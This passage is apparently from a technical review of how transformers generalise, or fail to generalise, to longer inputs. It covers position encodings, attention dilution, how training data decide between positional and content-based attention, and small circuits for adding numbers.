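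Han and colleagues calculated how often such a head would find the target by chance. If the highest logit falls on one of the untrained positions before the last token, it is equally likely to fall on any of them. They simulated a head fitted at length 20 and run at length 30, where there are nine such positions. The highest logit fell on one of the nine 30% of the time, and on the target 3.4% of the time.

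### Repairs at test time

Singh and colleagues tried three ways to supply the missing vectors without retraining. They interpolated the embedding table, reused the last trained vector for all later positions (clamping), and rescaled the indices to fit the trained range. Accuracy stayed at 0.05 to 0.06.

In the example with K = 3 and length 24, clamping gives the last token the vector of position 16. The head then reads position 13, as it did for sequences of length 16, but the answer is at position 21. Rescaling gives the token at position i the index 2i/3, so the last token gets index 16. The head attends to index 13, which now falls between positions 19 and 20. Three steps in the rescaled index correspond to four and a half tokens, so rescaling changes the distance that the task requires. Interpolating the table stretches distances in the same way.

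On this task, the model would answer correctly for a longer sequence if it were fed only the last 16 tokens, numbered from 1 to 16, because that is an ordinary training input. The head has learned a rule that works for these indices, and the other repairs fail because they don't present the longer sequence in a form that fits the rule.

### The same failure in a larger model

A one-layer model without a feed-forward network is far from a real language model, so Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two layers, four heads per layer and feed-forward networks. They again trained on lengths up to 16, but this model had to output the token three places back at every position, not only at the end.

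The RoPE model scored 1.00 at length 48. The table compares the absolute-embedding model with one that answers correctly only at the first 16 positions.

| Test length | Accuracy with absolute embeddings | Share of positions in the trained range |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The close match means the accuracy declines gradually only because it is an average over positions. The model remains correct at positions 1 to 16 and drops to chance from position 17 onward. The early positions are unaffected because of the causal mask, which makes the token at position 10 attend to the same ten tokens whether the sequence has 16 tokens or 48.

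### Why RoPE accuracy still erodes

The RoPE head always favours the right token, but softmax makes all tokens share one unit of attention, and a longer sequence has more of them. Singh and colleagues write the target's attention weight at length L as

1 / (1 + (L − 1)·r),

where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's. If each of them gets 2% as much attention as the target, the target's share is 0.77 at length 16 and 0.52 at length 48. The peak stays in place while its height falls. This is attention dilution.

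In the trained models, r stayed nearly constant as the sequences grew, because the logits level off at large distances. For K = 1, a fitted curve of this form gives the target a weight of 0.87 at length 16 and 0.54 at length 48. For K = 2, the weight falls only from 0.86 to 0.73, which is consistent with that model's accuracy, still 1.00 at length 48. The model can answer correctly as long as the target outweighs the other tokens, whose weight is split among many different answers.

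Dilution is weaker in wider heads, which have more rotation speeds and so a sharper peak. At 128 coordinates it almost disappeared. Splitting the 64 coordinates among four heads made dilution worse. With K = 2, the highest average attention weight at length 48 fell from 0.69 with one head to 0.30 with four. RoPE removes the sudden failure at an unseen index, but the model can still fail if the length increases enough.

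### Why ALiBi can read one place back but not two

ALiBi logits also depend on position only through distance, so whatever rule the head learns carries over to longer sequences. The ALiBi model of Singh and colleagues scored about 0.97 with K = 1, but with K = 2 it attended to the token one place back and scored 0.11 to 0.13.

ALiBi's positional part always ranks the last token first and the token before it second. To read one place back, the head only has to stop the last token from attending to itself, which it can do through content by giving a low logit whenever the query and key tokens are the same. To read two places back, it would also have to exclude the token in between, which could be any of the 20. The head can't identify that token by its content, and ALiBi's distance penalty always ranks it above the target.

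Even the K = 1 result is fragile. In Han and colleagues' experiments, one-layer, one-head ALiBi models scored 18% on reading the previous token at length 60, while models with two layers and four heads scored 100%. It is unclear which difference between the two set-ups accounts for the gap between 18% and 97%.

Singh and colleagues also tested the kind of learned bias used in the language model T5, which has one trainable number for each smaller distance and one shared by all large distances. This bias can favour any distance, so the model learned every K they tried. But its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences, because the distant tokens share one bias and dilute the attention faster.

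### Training with randomised indices

If untrained vectors cause the failure, training all of them should help. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, did this without training on longer sequences. At each training step they drew a sequence length of at most 40, drew that many different indices between 1 and 2,048, and assigned them to the tokens in increasing order. A sequence of five tokens might have the positions 31, 402, 977, 1,350 and 1,988. They assigned positions the same way at test time, on lengths from 41 to 500.

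They compared encodings on 15 algorithmic tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on some of these tasks, averaged over all the new lengths, for the best of 30 runs. Chance is 20% for bucket sort and 50% for the other tasks shown.

| Task | Learned absolute | Learned absolute, randomised | Relative, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Bucket sort | 25.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
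| Binary addition | 49.8 | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| Reverse string | 50.7 | 52.9 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate string | 50.8 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

Ordinary learned embeddings stayed at or near chance, which Ruoss and colleagues also attribute to the untrained vectors. With randomised indices, learned embeddings reached near-perfect accuracy on the first two tasks but hardly improved at reversing or duplicating a string.

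The tasks differ in how precisely the model has to locate a token. Even pairs only requires comparing the first and last symbols, which always have the lowest and highest indices. Bucket sort doesn't depend on input order. To reverse or duplicate a string, the model has to match each output with one exact input position, and random gaps make this harder. Forty indices drawn from 2,048 are about 50 apart on average, but the gaps vary, so a model can't find the token three places back by subtracting three from the current index.

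Randomised indices may therefore not fix the one-layer head's failure on the fixed-distance task, and Singh and colleagues did not test whether they would. The head would have to find the third-highest index below its own, which is more like counting than matching two vectors.

Chang and Bisk used a random starting number, which keeps neighbouring indices one apart. But if no training sequence is longer than 16 tokens, the model never compares position 40 with position 5, so training doesn't control the logit between them.

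Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, proved that absolute embeddings can fail at unseen lengths in a simplified model without softmax. The attention weight between two positions is the dot product of their position vectors, and the correct output at each position is a weighted sum of the inputs there and at its two neighbours. In the basic version, only the first few positions contain data during training, and the rest contain zeros. Training with slight weight decay shrinks the position vectors for the unused positions to about zero, so the model gives no useful output there.

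Sabbaghi and colleagues then moved the block of data along the sequence during training, so that every position received some. They proved, for a version of the task without neighbours, that each vector's product with itself is correct, but the products between different vectors are large when they should be zero. The model fails when all positions contain data at once, even though training covered every index. The method of Ruoss and colleagues largely avoids this gap in training, because any two of the 2,048 indices can occur together. Each pair should do so about 250 times over their two million training steps.

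Sabbaghi and colleagues' simplified model generalised with a relative encoding, but Singh and colleagues' RoPE model without softmax did not. This is probably because Sabbaghi and colleagues gave each distance its own vector, so weight decay can set all the unneeded vectors to zero, which is their correct value. RoPE computes the score for every distance from the same few rotations, so fitting the scores at the trained distances also changes the scores at other distances.

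More recently, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, extend random sampling to positions that are not whole numbers and report better results on longer inputs. They apply the method to encodings that can be computed for any number, such as sinusoidal encoding, RoPE and ALiBi. An ordinary table of learned embeddings has rows only for whole-number positions, so it can't be used directly with this method.

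### How far the pattern extends

Reading a token at a fixed distance is the most favourable case for a relative encoding, and the contrast with absolute encodings is weaker on broader sets of tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared positional methods on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, addition, sorting and parity. For the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on problems up to length 20 and tested up to length 40. NoPE and the T5 bias did best overall, followed by ALiBi, then RoPE and sinusoidal encoding.

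The comparison left out learned embeddings, so it isn't evidence about untrained vectors. It is consistent with a remark in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) that RoPE may impair length generalisation in practice.

Han and colleagues prove that if a head's positional score depends only on distance and has a single highest peak, the head always reads the same distance back once the sequence is long enough. This explains part of RoPE's difficulty. To copy the first half of a sequence into the second half, a model must read back half the total length, which is 10 tokens at length 20 and 30 tokens at length 60. A head that reads a fixed distance back can't do this at every length, and their one-head RoPE models scored 10% on this task at length 60. The theorem covers only a single head that ignores content. Larger models, such as those of Kazemnejad and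 colleagues, can avoid this limit by using token identities or several heads.

*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, September 2026) avoids unseen positions by keeping the context at 256 tokens and varying the distance between the original tokens and the place where the model has to copy them. One marker came after the ten tokens to be copied, and a second marker showed where to reproduce them. The distance was 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the tests. A model that found the first marker by its identity and copied from there could work at any distance.

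The eight-layer models were all accurate at the trained distances. At new distances, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, even though RoPE had been trained on every rotation angle in the test. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, but the runs differed little. Training on a wider range of distances helped, but the gains grew more slowly than the range. Small NoPE models struggled to learn the task even at the trained distances.

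These results show that transformers can become tied to the layouts they saw in training even when every position is familiar. But Nevermann and Gros did not examine how the models found the tokens or test learned absolute embeddings, so we can't tell from their study whether such embeddings would cause a further failure once all their vectors had been trained.

### A missing vector or a narrow rule

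The untrained position vectors are enough to explain why absolute embeddings fail on the fixed-distance task, without assuming an algorithm that researchers cannot read. At the training lengths, the head reads the token K places back, and we know which term of the logit lets it do so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned position tables do not extend to new lengths, but it does not support the claim that positional solutions are hard to interpret.

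This failure also doesn't show that the head learned a positional shortcut. With K = 3, the answer moves from position 5 to position 13 across training lengths from 8 to 16, and the head follows it perfectly. The head favours a fixed position only when the last token has an untrained position vector.

The head could still have learned nine separate rules, one for each position where a training sequence can end, instead of one general rule for reading three positions back. Testing it on shorter sequences could show which it learned. In a sequence of length 7, every position vector has been trained, but no training sequence ended at position 7. A head with the general rule should read position 4, while a head with nine separate rules would have no rule for this case. Singh and colleagues report no test below length 12.

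## How training data decide between a positional and a content-based solution

On the fixed-distance task, the model with absolute embeddings failed because it was tested at positions whose vectors had never been updated during training. A model can also fail when every position appeared in training, if it has learned where the relevant token was rather than what identifies it. Two groups have worked out mathematically when a small transformer learns each kind of rule. Kawata and colleagues varied the layout of the training sequences, while Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, varied the number of training examples.

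### Two rules with the same training loss

In Kawata and colleagues' trigger task, the model has to output the token that followed the first of two identical triggers. With l fillers in each of the two equal stretches, the input has T = 2l + 3 tokens, and the answer is at the midpoint, position l + 2 or (T + 1)/2. Writing t for the trigger, o for the answer and dots for filler, the input with l = 3 is

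`. . . t o . . . t`

Trigger matching and the midpoint rule both find the answer here, at position 5. With fillers of 1 and 5, only trigger matching does:

`. t o . . . . . t`

The answer is now at position 3, but the midpoint rule still reads position 5.

The filler length l can vary between training sequences, but the two stretches within a sequence are always equal. The midpoint rule therefore gives the right answer on every training sequence, however many lengths the data contain. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the training loss alone doesn't determine which one the model uses. That depends on which rule training builds more strongly.

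### What one gradient step writes into the attention matrix

Kawata and colleagues show how training data determine which solution a single attention layer learns. An induction head normally takes two layers. The first copies the identity of the preceding token into each token's vector, and the second attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one. Kawata and colleagues build the copying step into the input, where the vector at each position has three one-hot blocks encoding its index, its token and the preceding token.

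All weights start at zero, and training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on W, the combined query-key matrix. With zero weights, each of the T tokens gets 1/T of the attention. The answer is always among the input tokens, so after the step on the value matrix, attending to a token makes the model slightly more likely to output that token. In the same way, attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that token's predecessor.

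The gradient step on W then raises attention to the tokens that help the prediction. For l = 3, these are the token at position 5, which is the answer, and the token at position 6, whose vector encodes the answer as the previous token. The step strengthens links between the features that the last token has in every training sequence and those that the helpful tokens always have. The last token is always the trigger, at index 9. The helpful tokens are always at indices 5 and 6, and the one at 5 always comes right after the trigger. Fillers and answers are random, so their contributions average out.

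Two features on the query side and two on the key side give four kinds of link, one for each term of an attention logit.

| Link in W | Place read with fillers of 3 and 3 | Place read with fillers of 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| index 9 to indices 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| trigger to indices 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| index 9 to the token after the trigger | 5 | 3 |
| trigger to the token after the trigger | 5 | 3 |

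One gradient step thus writes both the midpoint rule and the trigger-matching rule into the same matrix. The rules agree on the training layout but compete on the shifted one. Kawata and colleagues leave the two mixed links out of their explanation of this competition, though their proof includes them. The remaining links are the midpoint link, from index 9 to index 5, and the matching link, from the trigger to the token after it. These two links are about equally strong with one trigger and one filler length.

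### Why mixed lengths weaken the midpoint links

Training data with several lengths or several triggers shift the balance towards the content-based solution. Each filler length strengthens its own midpoint link, from index 9 to index 5 for l = 3 and from index 11 to index 6 for l = 4. A test sequence of nine tokens activates only the link from index 9, which training on other lengths doesn't strengthen. The matching link doesn't involve indices, so sequences of every length strengthen it.

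Using several triggers has the opposite effect because each trigger token has its own coordinate and therefore its own matching link. That link grows only when its trigger appears, while the midpoint links grow regardless of which trigger a sequence contains.

Both effects appear in a small calculation with two equally common triggers. A sequence of T tokens strengthens its links in proportion to 1/T, because each token starts with that share of the attention. If a fraction q of the training sequences has length T, the midpoint link for that length has strength q/T. Each matching link has a strength equal to half the sum of q/T over all lengths.

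| Link | Only l = 3 | l from 3 to 8, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| index 9 to index 5 | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| index 11 to index 6 | none | 0.015 |
| index 19 to index 10 | none | 0.009 |
| each trigger to the token after it | 0.056 | 0.038 |

With a single length, the midpoint link is twice as strong as the matching link, but with six lengths, the matching link is twice as strong as the strongest midpoint link. Softmax then exaggerates the difference, because the learning rate is large and the logits are far apart.

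Kawata and colleagues trained the model on each of these two sets of lengths, with two triggers and a vocabulary of 16, and plotted W. After training on l = 3 alone, the link from index 9 to index 5 stood out and the matching links were weak. After training on lengths 3 to 8, the matching links dominated, and the midpoint links formed a faint diagonal line.

### The max-sum ratio

The comparison between the strongest midpoint link and the accumulated matching signal leads to a measure of how varied the training layouts are. Let q(l) be the share of training sequences with filler length l. The max-sum ratio is

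R = (largest value of q(l)/l) / (sum of q(l)/l over all lengths).

R uses l instead of T = 2l + 3, which simplifies the formula but changes the value somewhat. For lengths 3 to 8, R is 0.27, whereas using T would give 0.24.

If all sequences have the same filler length, the largest term is the whole sum and R is 1. If l is uniform on 1 to 10, every q(l) is 1/10 and cancels. The largest term is then 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, and R is 0.34. If l is uniform on 10 to 19, the largest term is 0.1, the sum is 0.72, and R is 0.14. Both ranges contain ten lengths, but 1/l varies much less between 10 and 19, so the largest term is a smaller share of the sum.

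Kawata and colleagues prove that the ratio R determines which rule the model learns. Their theorem has two thresholds, both of order 1/N, where N is the number of possible triggers. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model answers correctly for every pair of filler lengths that fits into the maximum input. If R is above the upper threshold, the model fails on some inputs. The theorem doesn't cover values between the thresholds or specify the thresholds' constant factors, so we can't tell from R = 0.34 alone whether a particular model will generalise.

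Kawata and colleagues prove the failure by constructing an input that the model gets wrong. They take the length with the strongest midpoint link, move the first trigger well away from its usual place, and use the same token for all the filler. The midpoint link then leads to that filler token, and the model outputs it. This proves that failures exist above the threshold but doesn't show how common they are.

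Increasing the number of triggers, N, makes the midpoint rule more likely to win here, although one might expect more varied triggers to favour a content-based rule. With twenty triggers, each matching link gets a twentieth of the signal, so the layouts have to be far more varied to compensate. This happens because the triggers have separate coordinates, so nothing the model learns about one carries over to another. Learned embeddings could let triggers share part of the matching rule, which would probably weaken the effect.

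### The cost of longer sequences

Adding more lengths lowers R inefficiently if the range starts with very short sequences. A uniform range that starts at 1 needs about 740 lengths to bring R down to 0.14, while one that starts at 10 needs only ten. In general, the number of lengths has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers if the range starts at 1, but only in proportion to N if it starts near N.

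However, longer sequences take more computation, because attention compares every token with every other. Kawata and colleagues measure this computation by the average of l² and look for the distribution that minimises it while keeping R no higher than 1/N. This distribution uses the lengths 1 to N, each in proportion to its length. With ten triggers, length 10 appears ten times as often as length 1. All values of q(l)/l are equal, so R is exactly 1/10.

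| Filler lengths in training | Max-sum ratio | Average of l² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 9 |
| 1 to 10, equally often | 0.34 | 38.5 |
| 1 to 100, equally often | 0.19 | 3,383.5 |
| 10 to 19, equally often | 0.14 | 218.5 |
| 1 to 10, in proportion to length | 0.10 | 55 |

The distribution in the last row has a lower ratio than the uniform range from 10 to 19, at about a quarter of the cost. It minimises the cost per sequence, but a different distribution might need fewer sequences. The theorem's proof assumes at least four fillers in each stretch, so the guarantee doesn't cover the rows with shorter stretches, which only illustrate how the ratio behaves.

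### Experiments with one layer and with three

Kawata and colleagues tested the prediction by training the one-layer model on many ranges of filler length, all between 3 and 15. They trained each model on 8,192 sequences. The test inputs had the same total lengths as the training inputs, but the first trigger was in a different position. For a given minimum filler length, accuracy on these inputs tended to rise with the maximum. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range of lengths to succeed, as the theorem predicts.

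The wrong answers also fit the analysis. Some models output the token at the midpoint, mostly when the minimum and maximum were close together. Others output the token at the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the last trigger was. The mixed link from the trigger to fixed indices would produce this second error, since short sequences strengthen that link most. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

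Taking two gradient steps from zero weights is far from ordinary training, and the built-in predecessor block removes half of what an induction head has to learn. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward networks, separate query and key matrices and no predecessor block. They updated all its weights at once, using AdamW, a standard optimiser. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, only one of them a trigger, and filler lengths went up to 40. Wider ranges of filler lengths again gave higher accuracy on the shifted layouts and fewer positional errors, but the change was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

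This is the better evidence that layout variety matters outside the theory, but it has two limitations. Training stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so we don't know whether longer training would have changed the rule. The input also still kept index and token in separate coordinates, whereas ordinary absolute embeddings add the two vectors together. The bracket-counting models used ordinary learned embeddings, and those with absolute positions did not learn to ignore the positions.

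Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise with relative encodings. The answer is always l + 1 places before the last trigger, so a RoPE head trained only on l = 3 could learn to read four places back. If training includes several values of l, no fixed distance works, so a single head that ignores content would have no equivalent of the midpoint rule, though a deeper network might still compute one.

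### A counting task with two accurate solutions

The midpoint rule is easy to condemn, since it breaks as soon as the answer moves. Other positional solutions are harder to fault. Cui and colleagues give an example with the histogram task, where the model has to report, for each token in a sequence, how often that token occurs. For the input

`A B B C A B`

the correct output is 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. Their sequences had 15 tokens from an alphabet of 15. The model had one attention layer, a feed-forward network and learned absolute embeddings.

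To see which solutions were possible, Cui and colleagues held some weights at zero during training. In one version, the attention logits could depend only on positions, and in the other, only on the tokens' identities. They trained both versions on 35,000 sequences and averaged the results over ten runs. The positional version reached a test accuracy of 99.89% and the semantic version 99.90%. ("Semantic" is Cui and colleagues' word for attention that depends on which tokens are present.)

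They then unfroze the weights, added a little random noise and continued training. The weights should have drifted away from any solution that was an artefact of the freezing, but they moved only about 0.6 for the positional solution and 0.5 for the semantic one, compared with about 160 during the original training. The attention patterns also remained positional in the first case and semantic in the second. The same network can therefore reach either solution and stay near it as training continues.

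In the semantic solution, identical tokens attend more to each other. In the positional solution, the feed-forward network does the counting, and the attention pattern is almost the same for every input. Each token attends mostly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention evenly.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, explain how a transformer can count when its attention ignores the tokens. In the example above, an even average over the input contains one third of A's vector, one half of B's and one sixth of C's. If the vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, the feed-forward network can measure each share separately. It must then pick out the share of the current token. Behrens and colleagues call this inventory-based counting, because the network needs an entry for every token in the alphabet. In relation-based counting, attention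 compares the tokens and the feed-forward network reads the result along a single direction.

In Behrens and colleagues' constructions with orthogonal vectors, relation-based counting can work with one hidden unit in the feed-forward network, while inventory-based counting needs at least as many hidden units as there are tokens in the alphabet. Their trained models broadly matched this, and those with fixed attention patterns needed the larger networks. So with an alphabet of 32, a model can use a positional solution only if its feed-forward network is wide enough, whatever the training data.

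Behrens and colleagues' models had no position embeddings, so their account of inventory counting explains Cui and colleagues' positional solution only by analogy. If the analogy holds, the solution is positional in a weak sense. Its attention depends on positions, not tokens, but it follows the same rule at every position, and reordering the input would reorder the output in the same way. It doesn't rely on where particular tokens appeared in training, so it isn't a positional shortcut.

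It could still fail on longer inputs. A token that occurs four times among 30 makes up the same share of an even average as one that occurs twice among 15, so a feed-forward network trained only on length 15 would probably output two in both cases. Cui and colleagues kept the length fixed, so their accuracies show only that a positional solution can do as well as a semantic one at that length.

### From positional to semantic attention as data grow

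The histogram experiment shows that both kinds of solution exist but not when training data favour one of them. For that, Cui and colleagues analysed a simpler model that they could solve mathematically. Each input is a sentence of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, and each token is a vector of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. A fixed "teacher" mixes the two tokens with an attention matrix, and a "student" has to learn the same mixing from examples. The teacher's matrix is

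(1 − ω) · softmax(x q\* q\*ᵀ xᵀ / d) + ω · A.

The softmax part is semantic because its weights depend on how each token projects onto a hidden direction q\*. The matrix A is the same for every sentence, so that part is positional. In the main experiments, A gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other token. The number ω sets the mixture, from a purely semantic task at ω = 0 to a purely positional one at ω = 1.

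The student is an attention layer that can learn only one direction, q. It adds a position vector to each token (p to the first and −p to the second) and projects the sums onto q. The logit between two tokens is the product of their projections.

If q points along p, the first token's projection is a positive number m and the second's is −m, ignoring the contribution of the tokens themselves. Each token then has a logit of m² with itself and −m² with the other token, so softmax gives it a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−2m²)) on itself. With m = 0.45, this weight is 0.6, so the student reproduces A without using the tokens. If q points along q\* instead, the position vectors don't affect the projections, and the student's attention depends on the content, as in the semantic part of the teacher.

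Cui and colleagues found that these two choices correspond to two separate minima of the training loss. Which one is lower depends on α, the number of training sentences divided by d. For a wide range of ω, the positional minimum is lower when α is below a critical value, and the semantic minimum is lower when α is above it. In the limit of very large d, the best solution switches abruptly at this value. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with physical changes such as a metal becoming magnetic.

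The critical value rises with ω, because the semantic part of the target becomes weaker and takes more examples to detect. The positional solution needs less data, probably because the vector p is part of the student and is the same in every sentence, whereas the student has to estimate the d unknown numbers in q\* from examples.

To check whether attention gains anything from the semantic solution, Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a 2 × 2 table of mixing weights that don't depend on the tokens. With ω = 0.3 and little data, the attention layer had a higher test error than the table. The tokens still contribute to the layer's projections even in the positional solution, which probably adds noise that the table avoids. With enough data, the attention layer became more accurate than the table. In every setting they tried, this happened only at or beyond the point where the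 semantic minimum became the global one.

The model is much simpler than transformers used in practice. It has two tokens per sentence, one learned direction, the same weights for queries and keys, and no learned value matrix. In further experiments, Cui and colleagues found that the switch needed more data with separate query and key weights or with correlated tokens, and that a learned value matrix changed little. The switch therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one of these choices. However, the mathematical solution covers the main experiments only in the limit of large d, and its derivation assumes without proof that an iterative algorithm converges.

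### Whether training finds the better minimum

Training doesn't necessarily reach the solution with the lower loss. Cui and colleagues reached the semantic minimum by starting gradient descent at q\*, which requires knowing the answer in advance. They reached the positional minimum by starting at p.

They also trained from random starting weights with the optimiser Adam, using two training sentences per dimension. With d = 100, some runs ended at the semantic minimum and others at the positional minimum. At larger d, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. So the phase transition describes which solution fits the data best, but a network trained in the usual way may still end up with the other.

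Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, studied how training proceeds in a similar one-layer model trained on each example only once. In high dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to both the target direction and the position vectors. In d = 1,000 dimensions, its overlap with either is typically around 0.03. The loss is nearly flat there, and leaving this region takes most of the training examples.

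The number of examples needed in the early phase of training depends on how weakly the target affects the loss near the starting point. Arnaboldi and colleagues summarise this weakness with an exponent. When the exponent is 2, the number of examples grows slightly faster than d, and when it is 4, the number grows as d³. They prove that adding positional encoding can lower the exponent but never raise it, so position vectors may speed up this early phase.

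The speed-up doesn't necessarily favour the semantic solution, though. Arnaboldi and colleagues count the early phase as finished when the weights align with the target direction, with the position vectors, or with a mixture of both, so a model could leave the flat region sooner because it has found the positional direction. In the setting they took from Cui and colleagues, training did not always separate positional from semantic structure.

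### More data can also produce a positional pattern

Attention does not always shift from positional to content-based as training data increase. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to output the preceding token at each position. The correct attention pattern for this task is purely positional. It is also the first half of an induction head, the step that Kawata and colleagues built into their input.

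With 20 or 100 training sequences, the softmax layer spread its attention evenly over the whole input. At about 300, the previous-token pattern appeared and the loss dropped sharply. The pattern was clear by 800. The theory calculates the most probable attention pattern given the data, but Lavie and colleagues also saw the transition in networks trained with Adam. When they removed the softmax, the previous-token pattern emerged gradually.

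With more data, the model in this task moved from even attention to a positional rule, while Cui and colleagues' model moved from a positional rule to a semantic one. Both models first used a pattern that fits part of the target and needs few examples, then switched to one that fits better. Whether the better pattern is positional depends on the task.

Lavie and colleagues' result is also relevant to the trigger task. A network without the predecessor block has to learn the previous-token step before it can match triggers, but it can learn a midpoint link without that step. The one-layer theory may therefore underestimate how easily networks learn the shortcut instead. The three-layer networks had to learn the step themselves and still generalised better with more varied lengths, so having to learn it doesn't remove the benefit of variety.

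### Variety of layouts and quantity of data

Cui and colleagues' analysis seems to favour collecting more examples, while Kawata and colleagues' seems to favour varying the layouts. The difference depends on whether the positional solution makes errors on the training distribution. In Cui and colleagues' model it does, because it misses the semantic part of the target, and with enough examples these errors outweigh its advantage. In Kawata and colleagues' trigger task, the midpoint rule makes no errors in training. Their theorem shows that even with unlimited data, a model trained on a single filler length learns the shortcut if there are enough possible triggers.

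In the histogram task, as in the trigger task, both solutions are almost perfect on the training distribution, so training on more sequences of the same kind would do little to favour either. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the frozen weights determined which solution the model learned.

| | Trigger task | Solvable attention model |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | mix of filler lengths | number of examples per dimension |
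| Does the positional solution fit the training distribution? | yes, perfectly | only in part, unless ω = 1 |
| What favours the content-based solution | a low max-sum ratio | more examples |
| What the analysis covers | two gradient steps from zero weights | the lowest training loss, wherever training starts |
| Test on new layouts | yes | no, always two tokens |

Varying the filler length in the trigger task weakens the midpoint rule only indirectly, because the rule stays correct on every training sequence. Including sequences with unequal stretches of filler would be more direct, because the rule would then give wrong answers in training and the loss would penalise it. Kawata and colleagues kept the stretches equal in all their training data, so their results don't show how many unequal sequences this would take. Randomised position indices would keep the layout but spread the midpoint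 links over many pairs of indices, which might have an effect similar to mixing lengths.

More varied filler lengths can also increase the amount of data a model needs. Kawata and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for finite training sets. If the sequences are spread evenly over K filler lengths, the number of sequences that guarantees an accurate step on the query-key matrix grows in proportion to K, because each length has fewer examples from which to estimate its part of the gradient. A model may need less data than this in practice. In the one-layer experiments, the same 8,192 sequences were enough for the wider ranges to produce trigger matching.

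## Adding long numbers: per-digit circuits that can be read but do not extend

In the trigger task, a model can ignore position and search for the trigger. To add written numbers, it has to use position in some form, because a 7 can stand for seven, seventy or seven hundred depending on its place. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small transformers add, so addition is a good test of whether a computation split up by position is hard to interpret.

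### Lining up the digits

To add two numbers, a model has to pair the digits of equal place value. In the input

`57+68=`

the units digits, 7 and 8, are at positions 2 and 5. In

`157+268=`

they are at positions 3 and 7. A head that always read positions 2 and 5 would now pair a tens digit with a hundreds digit. A head that paired digits three places apart would match the 7 with the 6 of 268. The correct distance is one more than the number of digits in the second number, so neither fixed indices nor one fixed distance works for both inputs.

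Leaving out the position signal doesn't solve the problem. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, prove that a one-layer model with no positional encoding (NoPE) gives the same first answer token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens and end in the same token, such as `12+34=` and `21+43=`. They calculate that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit additions right.

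Experimenters therefore often change the input format, for example by padding numbers with zeros to a fixed width. The first example becomes `057+068=`, so its units digits are also at positions 3 and 7. A rule based on fixed positions or a fixed distance then works for all numbers up to that width, but wider numbers need a wider layout, which changes the distance again.

Another common change is to write the answer backwards, units digit first, so that the model produces digits in the order that carries arise. In the usual order, the first answer digit can depend on every digit of the input, as in 555 + 444 = 999 and 555 + 445 = 1000. If the inputs are also reversed, each number starts with its units digit. The units digits are then at positions 1 and 4 in `75+86=` but at positions 1 and 5 in `751+862=`, so the distance between them still varies with the length of the numbers.

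*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) tests this on reversed, unpadded numbers, where the model outputs only the last digit of the sum. A GPT-2 model with a relative encoding succeeded only within the training lengths. A version whose encoding measured distances from the start token and the plus sign also worked on longer inputs. These two tokens mark where each number begins, so the second encoding supplies a contextual position.

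### A one-layer circuit for five digits

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer, three-head model that adds two five-digit numbers. The layout is fixed, with leading zeros and the answer's digits in the usual order, as in `00045+00055=000100`.

They describe the computation with three subtasks for each pair of digits. "Base add" gives the last digit of the pair's sum. "Make carry" records whether the sum is 10 or more. "Make sum 9" records whether it is exactly 9, in which case the pair passes on any carry it receives. To predict the thousands digit, one head does the base add for the thousands, another checks the hundreds for a carry or a sum of 9, and the third checks the tens for a carry. The feed-forward network then combines the results.

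At each step the heads move one place to the right in both numbers, so a plot of the attention looks like two staircases. The two digits the model must add are always 12 and 6 places back from the token at which it predicts their sum. In a ten-digit layout they would be 22 and 11 places back. Such a circuit could use fixed indices or fixed distances, and neither would work at another width. Quirke and Barez found the same staircases at 10 and 15 digits, but in models they had trained separately.

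They tested this account by ablation, which means overwriting part of the model's activity, for example with its average, to see what goes wrong. Ablating the first eleven tokens did no harm. From the equals sign onwards, ablating the heads at one step mostly caused errors in one answer digit. When they ablated the heads at the step for the thousands digit, that digit alone was wrong in 85 test questions, while the next most common error pattern occurred five times. On questions without carries, ablating the base-add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

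Quirke and Barez also predicted an error from their analysis of the circuit and then confirmed it. In 00445 + 00555, the carry starts in the units and should run through the tens and hundreds. For the thousands digit, the model detects that the hundreds sum to 9, but the tens also sum to 9 and produce no carry on their own. It cannot use the units for this digit, so it outputs 0 instead of 1. This confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than the staircases alone.

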